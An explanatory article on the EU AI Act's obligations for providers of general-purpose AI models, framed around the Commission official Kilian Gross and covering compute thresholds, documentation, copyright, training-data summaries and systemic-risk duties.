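# Kilian Gross on the EU AI Act's obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models

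## Who Kilian Gross is and which rules he explains

Kilian Gross is a German lawyer and European Commission official who led the team that drafted the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). Until late 2025 he was also deputy director of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. These models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, can perform many tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. The Act requires providers to give regulators, customers and the public certain information about each model. It requires more of providers whose models carry systemic risk, meaning a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market or society.

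### Career and public appearances

Gross started in the Commission's Legal Service and then spent five years in its energy department. In November 2015 he joined the private office of Commissioner Günther Oettinger, where he worked mainly on anti-fraud policy. According to ZEW's *CV of Kilian Gross*, he took over unit A/2 of DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, on 16 January 2020. The unit wrote the Commission's White Paper on AI and then, in April 2021, the proposal for the Act.

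IAPP's speaker biography, *Kilian Gross*, lists him as head of the unit "since 16 of June 2024". That is when the unit took on its new role in the AI Office as the unit for AI regulation and compliance, not when he arrived. In that role, it prepares guidance documents and implementing acts, supports the drafting of codes of practice and follows the work on technical standards.

He has since left the AI Office. MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* (2025) reported his appointment on 26 November 2025, with no start date yet. EBRAINS's *Kilian Gross* (2025), a biography for a research summit, describes the AI Office as a former post and his new directorate as responsible for supercomputing, quantum technology and chips.

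His documented appearances on AI policy from 2024 on are these:

- **15 May 2024, Bundestag, Berlin.** The German parliament's digital committee held a public hearing on how much room the Act leaves to national governments. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024) is the verbatim record. IEU Monitoring (2024) reported that Gross spoke about the planned AI Office.
- **21 November 2024, IAPP Europe Data Protection Congress, Brussels.** The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, billed him for "AI Act in Action 4: Distributed Enforcement, Impacts and Interplay". The date follows from the timetable in IAPP's *AI governance* (2024).
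- **Around December 2024, Spain's sandbox pilot.** A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which companies test AI systems before launch. The slides, Gross, in *A Europe's vision for AI*, cover EU policy and sandboxes and leave out the duties of model providers.
- **21 May 2025, CPDP conference, Brussels.** CPDP's *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks of AI* lists him on a panel that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights organised. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, confirmed that the AI Office took part.
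- **17 September 2025, AI & Data Summit, Berlin.** The German digital industry association Bitkom scheduled an hour with him. Its programme entry, Bitkom's *Workshop European Commission* (2025), has no subject.
- **2025, AI Policy Summit.** He discussed European perspectives on global AI policy with the Swiss diplomat Thomas Schneider, according to RegHorizon's *Global Vision for AI Policy* (2026).
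- **20 November 2025, IAPP congress, Brussels.** His IAPP biography lists him for a session on data protection law and the Act, but he probably did not speak. The agenda in IAPP's *Bridging GDPR and the AI Act* (2025) has Joanna Jużak of the AI Office instead.

On the day of the CPDP panel, MLex asked Gross whether the Act could become an international benchmark, as the EU's data protection law had. He called it a "pretty compelling" example for other jurisdictions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI Act still a compelling role model for regulation*). He granted that they might take some time to follow and might differ from Europe in their priorities and appetite for risk.

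Gross's colleagues spoke at events that dealt more directly with the rules for general-purpose AI models. *Brussels Privacy Symposium 2024* (Marcu, Rovilos and Şerban, 2024) reports that Yordanka Ivanova of his unit described how the AI Office was preparing to enforce them. Ivanova and two other officials ran the session announced in the European Commission's *Second Webinar on the architecture of the AI Act* (2024), which had general-purpose AI on its agenda. Sabrina Küspert represented the office at CPDP's *Over-enforcement or Under-protection*, a panel on enforcing these rules held on 23 May 2025. The panel *High-level Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence Risks and Compliance* (2025) was due to include an unnamed speaker from "the European AI Agency" on 12 May 2025, but there is no evidence that it was Gross.

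Very little of Gross's own explanation of the model rules is therefore public. No slide deck or press report from these appearances shows him explaining Articles 53 and 55, which contain the main duties, to a provider. The detail comes from the Act, Commission documents and his colleagues, so it would be wrong to attribute it to him.

### Why the proposal had no rules for these models

The proposal that Gross's unit drafted in 2021 contained no rules for general-purpose models. Gabriele Mazzini, who worked on the Act with him at the Commission, explained why in a talk on 29 April 2024, recorded in a machine-made transcript, Diplo's *Session-Unpacking the EU AI Act* (2024). The drafters wanted to regulate uses of AI according to their risk, rather than AI as a technology. They banned a few uses, set product-safety requirements for a longer list of "high-risk" ones, required only disclosure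 for some others, and left the rest free of new rules.

A scheme like this depends on what a system is for. Software that scores loan applicants is high-risk because of the decision it informs. Marcu and colleagues report Laura Caroli, a former European Parliament adviser, as saying that risk management also depends on purpose, since the provider of a high-risk system must assess risks according to the system's specific intended purpose. But a language model that can score applicants, write code and draft a wedding speech has no single intended purpose. Mazzini conceded that the later model rules do not really fit the risk-based scheme, although people keep trying to fit them in.

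ChatGPT arrived at the end of 2022, while the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, were working on the Act's text. Both decided that the Act had to deal with the technology, but in different ways. According to a Council negotiating document, the Council had added an Article 4b on general-purpose AI systems that might be put to high-risk uses, and would have let the Commission adjust the requirements later. The Parliament wrote an Article 28b with requirements for "foundation models", a name then common for large models that others build on.

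The two tiers came out of the attempt to reconcile these texts. At the negotiating session of 2 and 3 October 2023, the Commission orally suggested a "two-tier compromise solution". Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) relays a press account that the proposal included good practices such as documentation and testing for foundation models, with further obligations such as evaluations or outside audits to be considered. Stanford CRFM (2023) reported that talks had stalled by 1 December. Spain, which then chaired the Council, was pushing for two tiers, while France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements. The French developer Mistral AI was complaining loudly about the cost of compliance.

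The negotiators reached agreement on 8 December 2023. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the result to the Commission's guidance, the Spanish proposals, substance from the Parliament, structure from the Council, and ideas from the EU's existing laws on online platforms. All providers of general-purpose models got a basic set of duties, and providers of models with systemic risk got additional ones. The basic duties depend on what a model can do, regardless of how it is later used. This differs significantly from the 2021 design and makes the definition of a general-purpose model very important.

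### Which models, and who counts as the provider

In the law firm Steptoe's summary, the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into various downstream systems. The Act also requires the model to perform those tasks competently, and it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before market launch.

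"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the Commission's Guidelines of July 2025 offer an indicative criterion. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic, and the total is a proxy for the scale of training. The Commission chose the figure because it is roughly the amount of computation developers use to train a model with a billion parameters, the size that the Act's preamble links with generality. A billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token. The threshold is low by current standards, and the one for presuming systemic risk is a hundred times higher.

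The Commission allows for exceptions to the criterion in both directions. In one of its examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech exceeds the compute threshold and produces text, but falls outside the definition because it performs one narrow task. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is general and capable enough.

The provider is the person or body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. If a company commissions a model from a contractor and releases it under its own brand, the company is the provider, not the contractor. The form of release matters little, since both downloads and access through a programming interface count.

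If a developer outside Europe releases a model and another company builds it into a product for European customers, the original developer is the provider under the Guidelines, unless it has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution and use. If it has, the company that built the model into its product must meet the provider's duties.

The other situation is modification. Thousands of companies fine-tune other firms' models, which means training them further on their own data. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* notes that only significant modifications make a company a provider. The Guidelines' indicative threshold is a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a company would have to use more than 10^24 FLOP to modify it, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. A company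 that crosses the threshold has provider duties only for its modification.

### What binds and what does not

Three EU texts concern these providers, and they differ in legal force. The Act is a regulation, so it binds providers directly, with no need for national laws to carry it out.

The Guidelines, which the Commission published on 18 July 2025, are non-binding, as Paul, Weiss point out in a client memo. They state how the Commission reads the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A provider may dispute the 10^23 criterion in court. Still, the Commission has announced that it will base enforcement on its own reading, so a provider that ignores the Guidelines takes a considerable risk.

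The Code of Practice is voluntary. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (10 July 2025). A provider that signs and follows the Code can use it to show that it meets Articles 53 and 55. A provider that doesn't sign has the same duties and must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. Providers can opt out of parts of the Code, but Nemko Digital, a compliance firm, warns that they then lose its benefit for those parts. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, which the Act reserves for harmonised European standards. The Code may also change, since the European Commission plans to review it at least every two years.

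### Dates, powers and fines

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that first year, it expected providers of new models to cooperate informally with the AI Office's technical staff. Providers that had a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
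| 2 August 2025 | Duties apply to newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can investigate and fine |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, did not propose changing this calendar, including the 2027 date, or the fines for model providers. Its main purpose was to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. It also proposed that the AI Office supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would give the office more authority over the same firms. Stan (2026) confirmed in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, published days before the powers took effect, that they would start on schedule.

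Only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce the rules against model providers. National authorities, which enforce most of the Act, can ask it to step in. The Commission can demand documents and information. If those do not show whether a provider complies, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access through a programming interface or to the source code. It can then ask the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Downstream providers, the companies that build systems on someone else's model, have the right to lodge a complaint.

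The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in annual turnover risks a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, and also for withholding documents, supplying misleading information, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a measure the Commission has requested. It must first give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

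It is unclear how readily the Commission will use these powers. Two months after they took effect, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement.

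## What every provider must document and publish

Article 53(1) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

### Technical documentation

The provision in the European Commission's *Article 53* requires a provider to document how it trained and tested its model and what its evaluations found. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and hand it over if the AI Office or a national authority requests it, but it doesn't have to file anything when it releases the model.

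Model providers must give downstream providers a second set of information, enough for them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and to meet their own obligations under the Act. For instance, a bank that builds a loan-scoring system on a language model can hardly assess that system's risks without knowing what kind of data the model was trained on.

Annexes XI and XII to the Act list the minimum content of the two sets. They overlap a good deal.

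| Item | For the authorities (Annex XI) | For downstream providers (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Format of inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes, with their maximum size |
| Technical means needed for integration | Yes | Yes |
| Interaction with outside hardware and software | No | Yes |
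| Training data | Type, origin, curation, quantity, selection, checks for bias | Type, origin and curation |
| Training methods and main design choices | Yes | No |
| Computing power, training time, energy use | Yes | No |

A provider that does not know how much energy training consumed may estimate it from the computing power used. The Commission can set methods for measuring energy consumption and computing power so that companies' figures are comparable. It can also amend the two annexes as the technology changes.

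The Code's transparency chapter combines the lists in a single Model Documentation Form. Each entry is marked for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers, so a company can fill in the form once and extract the version each recipient should get. National authorities must obtain their part through the AI Office. Signatories also promise to answer downstream providers' requests for more information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, and to keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model's release.

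The Act treats trade secrets differently in the two sets of documentation. Officials must keep the documentation they receive confidential. A downstream provider may be a competitor, so the Act lets the model's provider protect its intellectual property and confidential business information when sharing the second set.

### Copyright policy

Developers copy huge numbers of copyrighted works when they assemble training data. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive permits such copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of content, even for commercial purposes. But if a rightsholder has expressly reserved the right to make these copies, the developer needs their authorisation. For material on the public internet, reserving the right means using an opt-out that software can read.

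Article 53(1)(c) builds on this rule by requiring providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting opt-outs with state-of-the-art technology. The policy is internal, but the AI Office can ask to see it. The Code encourages signatories to publish a summary.

The Code's copyright chapter turns the duty into specific commitments. When signatories crawl the web (collect pages automatically), they may not get around paywalls or other technical barriers. They must also skip sites that European courts or authorities have found to infringe copyright persistently and on a commercial scale. Their crawlers must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what crawlers should leave alone.

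The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) adds that signatories must follow later versions of robots.txt if the internet's standards body shows they are workable. They must also respect other suitable machine-readable signals, and the Commission is trying to get developers and rightsholders to agree on which signals qualify.

Signatories must also take technical precautions against a model reproducing protected training material in its answers, and must forbid infringing uses in their terms. They must name a contact person for rightsholders and deal with substantiated complaints within a reasonable time.

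The weakness of robots.txt is that it protects a location on the web rather than the copyrighted work itself. AEPO-ARTIS, a European performers' association, objects in *Commission states that GPAI models trained without respecting rights reservations* that once a producer has released a recording, performers lose control over whether identifying data accompanies it. A musician can announce an opt-out through a collecting society but has no way to attach it to the files that crawlers find. The Commission has been studying a central registry that would recognise works by digital fingerprint, which would address this problem more directly.

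Many developers take their data from organisations such as Common Crawl, which archives large parts of the web, or LAION, which prepares datasets. Article 53 does not bind these organisations because they are not model providers. João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, raises this problem in Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* and doubts that providers can secure an effective opt-out for material that someone else has already scraped. The first draft of the Code would have committed signatories to checking whether their data suppliers had respected opt-outs, but the final crawling commitments cover only crawlers that signatories run themselves or have others run for them.

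### Models trained outside the EU

According to Recital 106, a paragraph in the Act's preamble, the copyright duty extends to copying done abroad. This matters because most of the largest models come from American and Chinese companies. The rule is meant to stop any provider from gaining an advantage in the EU market by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's.

Quintais thinks the recital goes further than the law allows. He first objects that recitals explain legislation and, according to the Court of Justice, cannot create duties on their own. Article 53(1)(c) mentions a policy to comply with EU copyright law but does not extend that law to other countries.

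Quintais's second objection is that copyright is territorial. The law of the country where someone makes a copy decides whether the copy is lawful. If a company scrapes and trains entirely in the United States, American law governs those acts. Selling the finished model in Europe involves no further text and data mining, so he argues that it cannot breach Article 4 of the Directive. The provider might at most breach the AI Act, and he finds it odd to punish a company for not following EU copyright law when it followed all the copyright law that applied to it.

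Quintais also sets out the arguments of scholars who disagree. Abbamonte treats the duty as a condition of entry to the market, like a safety standard for imported toys. Rosati argues that once a model is on sale in the EU, the copying essential to it forms part of a process connected to the EU. Peukert proposes a middle course in which the duty depends on whether the provider scraped servers in the EU. Quintais takes a similar position and would apply EU law wherever the scraping itself has a clear link to EU territory.

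The market-entry argument seems to me the strongest reply to him, because it doesn't require EU copyright law to govern copying in California. The EU regularly sets conditions on how foreign firms make the goods it imports. But such a condition has to be in the binding text, and "a policy to comply with Union law on copyright" can be read as requiring compliance only where that law applies.

Quintais developed his case in a 2025 report for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. Preiss (2025), in *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality*, notes that Meta and Google, which would both benefit if Quintais's reading prevailed, supported the research. But the European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, shared his concern and had already called for clarification of the territorial scope in ECS (2025). The drafters of the Code removed their references to recital 106, a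 choice Quintais called prudent.

The Commission has since said that providers must respect opt-outs "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts underpinning the training" take place. AEPO-ARTIS quotes this from Commissioner Henna Virkkunen's answer on 20 February 2026 to a question from members of the European Parliament about the music generators Suno and Udio. AEPO-ARTIS concluded that models trained without respecting opt-outs cannot be deployed in the EU, which goes further than the sentences it quotes.

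Providers can infer from Virkkunen's answer how the AI Office is likely to proceed, but the answer does not bind the courts, and the quoted passages do not address Quintais's distinction between breaking the Act and infringing copyright. A breach of the Act exposes a provider to a Commission fine, while copyright infringement would let rightsholders sue for damages. A Hungarian case against Google, still pending when the Commission replied to Parliament in 2026, may clarify Article 4. As Preiss describes it, though, the case concerns a chatbot's output, not training abroad.

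### The public summary

Only the fourth duty produces a public document, a summary of the content used to train the model. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets its form. The summary is meant to help people exercise their rights, mainly copyright holders but also people whose personal data is in a training set. Researchers and downstream providers can also use it, for example to judge how well the data covers a language.

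The public summary of training content must cover every stage of training, from the first round to the final fine-tuning. It need not cover documents that a model only looks up while answering a question, unless the model learns from them.

The template's first section identifies the provider, the model and any earlier model it derives from. The provider then gives the latest date of its data, the languages covered and one of three size ranges for each type of data. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion.

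The second section deals with sources, and the level of detail varies considerably between them:

- Public datasets: the provider names and links each one that makes up more than 3% of its public data of that type, and describes the rest in general terms.
- Private datasets: for material licensed from rightsholders, the provider only confirms that it has such licences and gives the type of content. It names other private datasets only if their use is publicly known, and otherwise describes them.
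- Its own crawling: it names its crawlers, explains their purpose and behaviour, gives the collection period and the kinds of site visited, and lists the most-scraped domains.
- User data: it states whether it trained on conversations with its AI products or on data from its other services, and describes those services.
- Synthetic data: it names any model on the market whose output it used for training, and gives information about unreleased models used in the same way.
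- Anything else, such as books it scanned itself or examples written by paid annotators.

In the third section, the provider explains how it respected opt-outs and what it did to keep illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, out of the data.

The most specific thing a provider must disclose is a list of the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The 1,000-domain cap takes effect once a crawl covers more than 20,000 domains, a small number for a web crawl.

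The MLex article *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about this rule's scope. The most natural reading is that it covers a tenth of the domains by number. A provider could try to read it as covering the domains that together supply a tenth of the content, which would make the list far shorter.

A larger limitation is that the list covers only what the provider crawled itself or had crawled for it. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that relies on it can name the dataset and list no domains.

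### How much detail is enough

Rightsholders and civil society groups wanted much more than this. In the consultation on the template, they asked for a work-by-work account of all training data, according to slides from the AI Office (2025). Companies opposed naming individual works or web addresses and giving the exact proportions of the data mix. They argued that detailed disclosure could create security weaknesses and give away competitive advantages. The AI Office described its approach as "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe".

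Its January 2025 draft nevertheless required providers to disclose more than the final version does. They would have had to give the amount of data from each kind of source, whereas they now give one range for all sources combined. They would also have had to name their largest private datasets, including those not publicly known. The final version is stricter on public datasets, lowering the threshold for naming one from 5% to 3%. Euronews (2025) reported that News Media Europe, a publishers' group, had called even the draft "largely insufficient and even counterproductive".

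The Commission defends this result by citing the Act's wording. Article 53 requires a "summary", and recital 107 describes it as "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed". In the Commission's view, a list of individual works would go beyond that. The Commission recommends but does not require that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a domain that is missing from the list. A photographer with a small website may therefore learn nothing from the summary and have no right under the template to an answer. The AI Office will not check whether a particular work was used either, because the Act rules out work-by-work assessment.

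Open Future, a think tank that had proposed a more demanding template, considers the trade-secret argument weak. In its *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller argue that the leading developers all train on much the same material, namely everything publicly available, so complete summaries would look nearly identical and reveal nothing of commercial value. This is plausible for web text but less convincing for licensed archives, user data and the proportions in which a developer mixes its sources. Outsiders cannot test the claim without the disputed lists.

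Bruegel, an economics think tank, doubts that transparency would achieve its purpose in any case. Negotiating with millions of online rightsholders is expensive, and a deal with a small web publisher may cost more to make than the licence fee itself. This is a good reason not to expect disclosure to create a licensing market, but it applies less to the summary's other uses, such as enforcing an opt-out or checking what a company did with its users' data.

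### What providers have published

In the first months after the duty took effect, the biggest companies published almost nothing in the required form. Warso and Keller found only brief descriptions of training data for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series models. OpenAI's was one sentence mentioning public internet data and data from partners, users and human trainers.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, made the first systematic study of these summaries. In January 2026 they searched for summaries from six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found none. They found four from smaller organisations, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that Microsoft had not labelled as a summary under the Act. They scored each on up to 242 points, covering both the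 information given and how usable it was.

Apertus, a family of open Swiss models, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The Phi-4 document scored 33% and 25%. It left out whole sections, and one answer said only that Microsoft follows the relevant laws on personal information.

These scores do not measure legal compliance, because the researchers counted optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that disclosed more than they had to. A model can also score well because there is little to disclose about it. The image generator Bria 3.2, for example, was trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data.

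Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement in August 2026. By then, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the study's authors work, had found 39. Their *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that many were vague and hard to locate. Most providers acknowledged using Common Crawl but did not give the version, so nobody can work out which pages were included. No provider had named the websites it crawled. Some, including Mistral, did not identify their crawlers either, so website owners cannot block them by name.

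By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of which the Lab had graded. The best grades went mostly to smaller European and open projects, such as the French developer Pleias. Summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got C or C+ for transparency and C or D+ for usefulness. Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had also published summaries by then, whereas in August MiniMax was the only Chinese company with one. The Lab also listed 46 models that it believes need a summary but lack one, though it calls that analysis preliminary.

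The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news outlet Euractiv, reports that the office is investigating compliance with the summary duty in particular.

### An example

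Suppose a French company with 80 employees and modest revenue has signed the Code and sells access to a new language model with 12 billion parameters, trained on 6 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, training took 6 × 12 billion × 6 trillion, or about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is above the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model and far below the threshold for presuming systemic risk.

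Before release, the provider completes the Model Documentation Form, including the training compute and energy use, and keeps it on file. It sends the form to the AI Office only on request. A software firm that wants to build a customer-service assistant on the model receives the downstream part, which includes how much text the model can process, the model's licence, and the type and origin of its training data.

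The company also adopts its copyright policy, sets its crawler to obey robots.txt and puts a contact address for rightsholders on its website. If a newspaper has blocked the crawler, the company excludes the newspaper's site or negotiates a licence.

The public summary takes more work. Say the 6 trillion tokens came from these sources:

| Source | Tokens | What the company discloses |
|---|---|---|
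| Public datasets | 4 trillion | Name and link for each dataset above 120 billion tokens (3%), a general description of the others |
| Its own crawl of 300,000 domains | 1.5 trillion | Crawler name and behaviour, dates, types of site, and the top 1,000 domains |
| Licensed newspaper archive | 300 billion | That it has a licence and that the content is text |
| Output of another company's model | 200 billion | The model's name and a link to its summary |

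A large company with the same crawl would have to list 30,000 domains. Both would have to publish only that the total lies between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens, not the token counts in the table.

The company must publish the summary on its website by the day it releases the model, and alongside the model wherever else it distributes it. If the company continues to train the model on data the summary does not cover, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

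## How a model is classed as a systemic risk and what follows

The French company's model was trained with 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 4% of the 10^25 FLOP above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Above that threshold, a provider also has to test its model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the fullest official account of this classification, as there is no recorded explanation from Gross.

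### Two routes into the category

Article 51, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces, classes a model as a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

Assessing capabilities directly would require agreed benchmarks, which the Commission can set through delegated acts (secondary rules it adopts under a power in the Act). As a shortcut, the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a question-and-answer page that predates the final Code, a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros.

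The Commission expects the bar for "most advanced" to rise as models improve, but the compute threshold for presuming systemic risk does not rise with it. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A new model trained with that much compute would still trigger the presumption today, although GPT-4 is no longer one of the most advanced models.

### Calculating the compute

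For a typical language model, the Guidelines accept the approximation already applied to the French company's model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold, while training it on 20 trillion takes 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it. The model crosses the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

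The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token, but many newer models use only some of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP using all 671 billion parameters and 3.3 × 10^24 using 37 billion. The lower figure is much closer to the work the chips did and is well under the threshold.

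A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Guidelines' examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips at half their peak speed come to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

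The cumulative total includes the main training run, fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. A model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP in its main run can therefore still exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold, for instance with 3 × 10^24 of later training and 2 × 10^24 for generating private synthetic data.

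Providers may leave out the compute used for safety evaluations, failed experiments and training auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during training. They may also leave out the compute that went into a "parent" model whose outputs they used to teach a smaller one, a process called distillation. This last exclusion matters most, because a distilled model can come close to its parent's capability while its own compute stays under the threshold.

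The Guidelines allow an error of 30% in either direction. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have an actual figure of 1.04 × 10^25, slightly over the threshold.

### When someone else modifies the model

Further training by the original provider counts towards the same model, even after release. If another company trains the model further, the one-third rule determines whether that company becomes a provider itself.

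The threshold is relative because retraining a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than retraining a small one. A fixed number would have penalised companies that work with large models. If the modifier does not know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the Guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP for systemic-risk models and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others.

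A company that modifies a systemic-risk model enough to cross the modification threshold also takes on the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently qualify and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". For example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a modifier would need about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold.

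Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals can make it much more dangerous while using very little compute, so compute is a poor guide to the risk of this kind of modification. The Guidelines' underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third compute figure is only indicative. The Commission could therefore still argue that a company making such a modification is a provider, but a company reading the Guidelines would have little reason to expect this.

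### Notification and rebuttal

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity long before they train, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin then; otherwise, the provider has to keep monitoring. In the notification, the provider gives the compute to two significant figures and explains the method.

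The provider can argue in the same notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The most promising argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced, which the provider can support with benchmark results or, before training ends, forecasts of them. The Commission will also look at how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

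It will not accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe. In its view, the model still poses the risk the safeguards are meant to reduce, and the safeguards are part of the duty to mitigate that risk.

Filing a rebuttal does not suspend the duties. If the Commission intends to reject the rebuttal, the provider sees a draft decision and can respond. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

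### Designation

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. This is the route for models below the threshold, and Annex XIII lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the types of input and output
- benchmark results and other evidence of capabilities, including autonomy, scalability and access to tools
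- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The annex does not weight its criteria, and a model need not score highly on all of them. According to the European Commission's FAQ on the Act, autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for the models behind AI agents. Reach is harder to measure than a count of business users suggests, since a model may reach people through many other companies' products. A report by the Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes a way to measure it.

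A designated provider's extra duties start when the Commission informs it of the designation. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only if it gives objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The Commission can also designate a model if its provider failed to notify the Commission as required. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider also risks a fine.

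### The four duties

Article 55 states the additional duties briefly. The Code's safety and security chapter, which only providers of systemic-risk models need, sets out procedures for meeting them.

| Duty under Article 55 | What signatories of the Code do |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing | Test it themselves and, with limited exceptions, bring in independent evaluators |
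| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and hold back a model that exceeds it |
| Track, document and report serious incidents | Send the AI Office a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | Secure the model's parameters against outside attackers and insiders |

Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other risks, such as those to fundamental rights.

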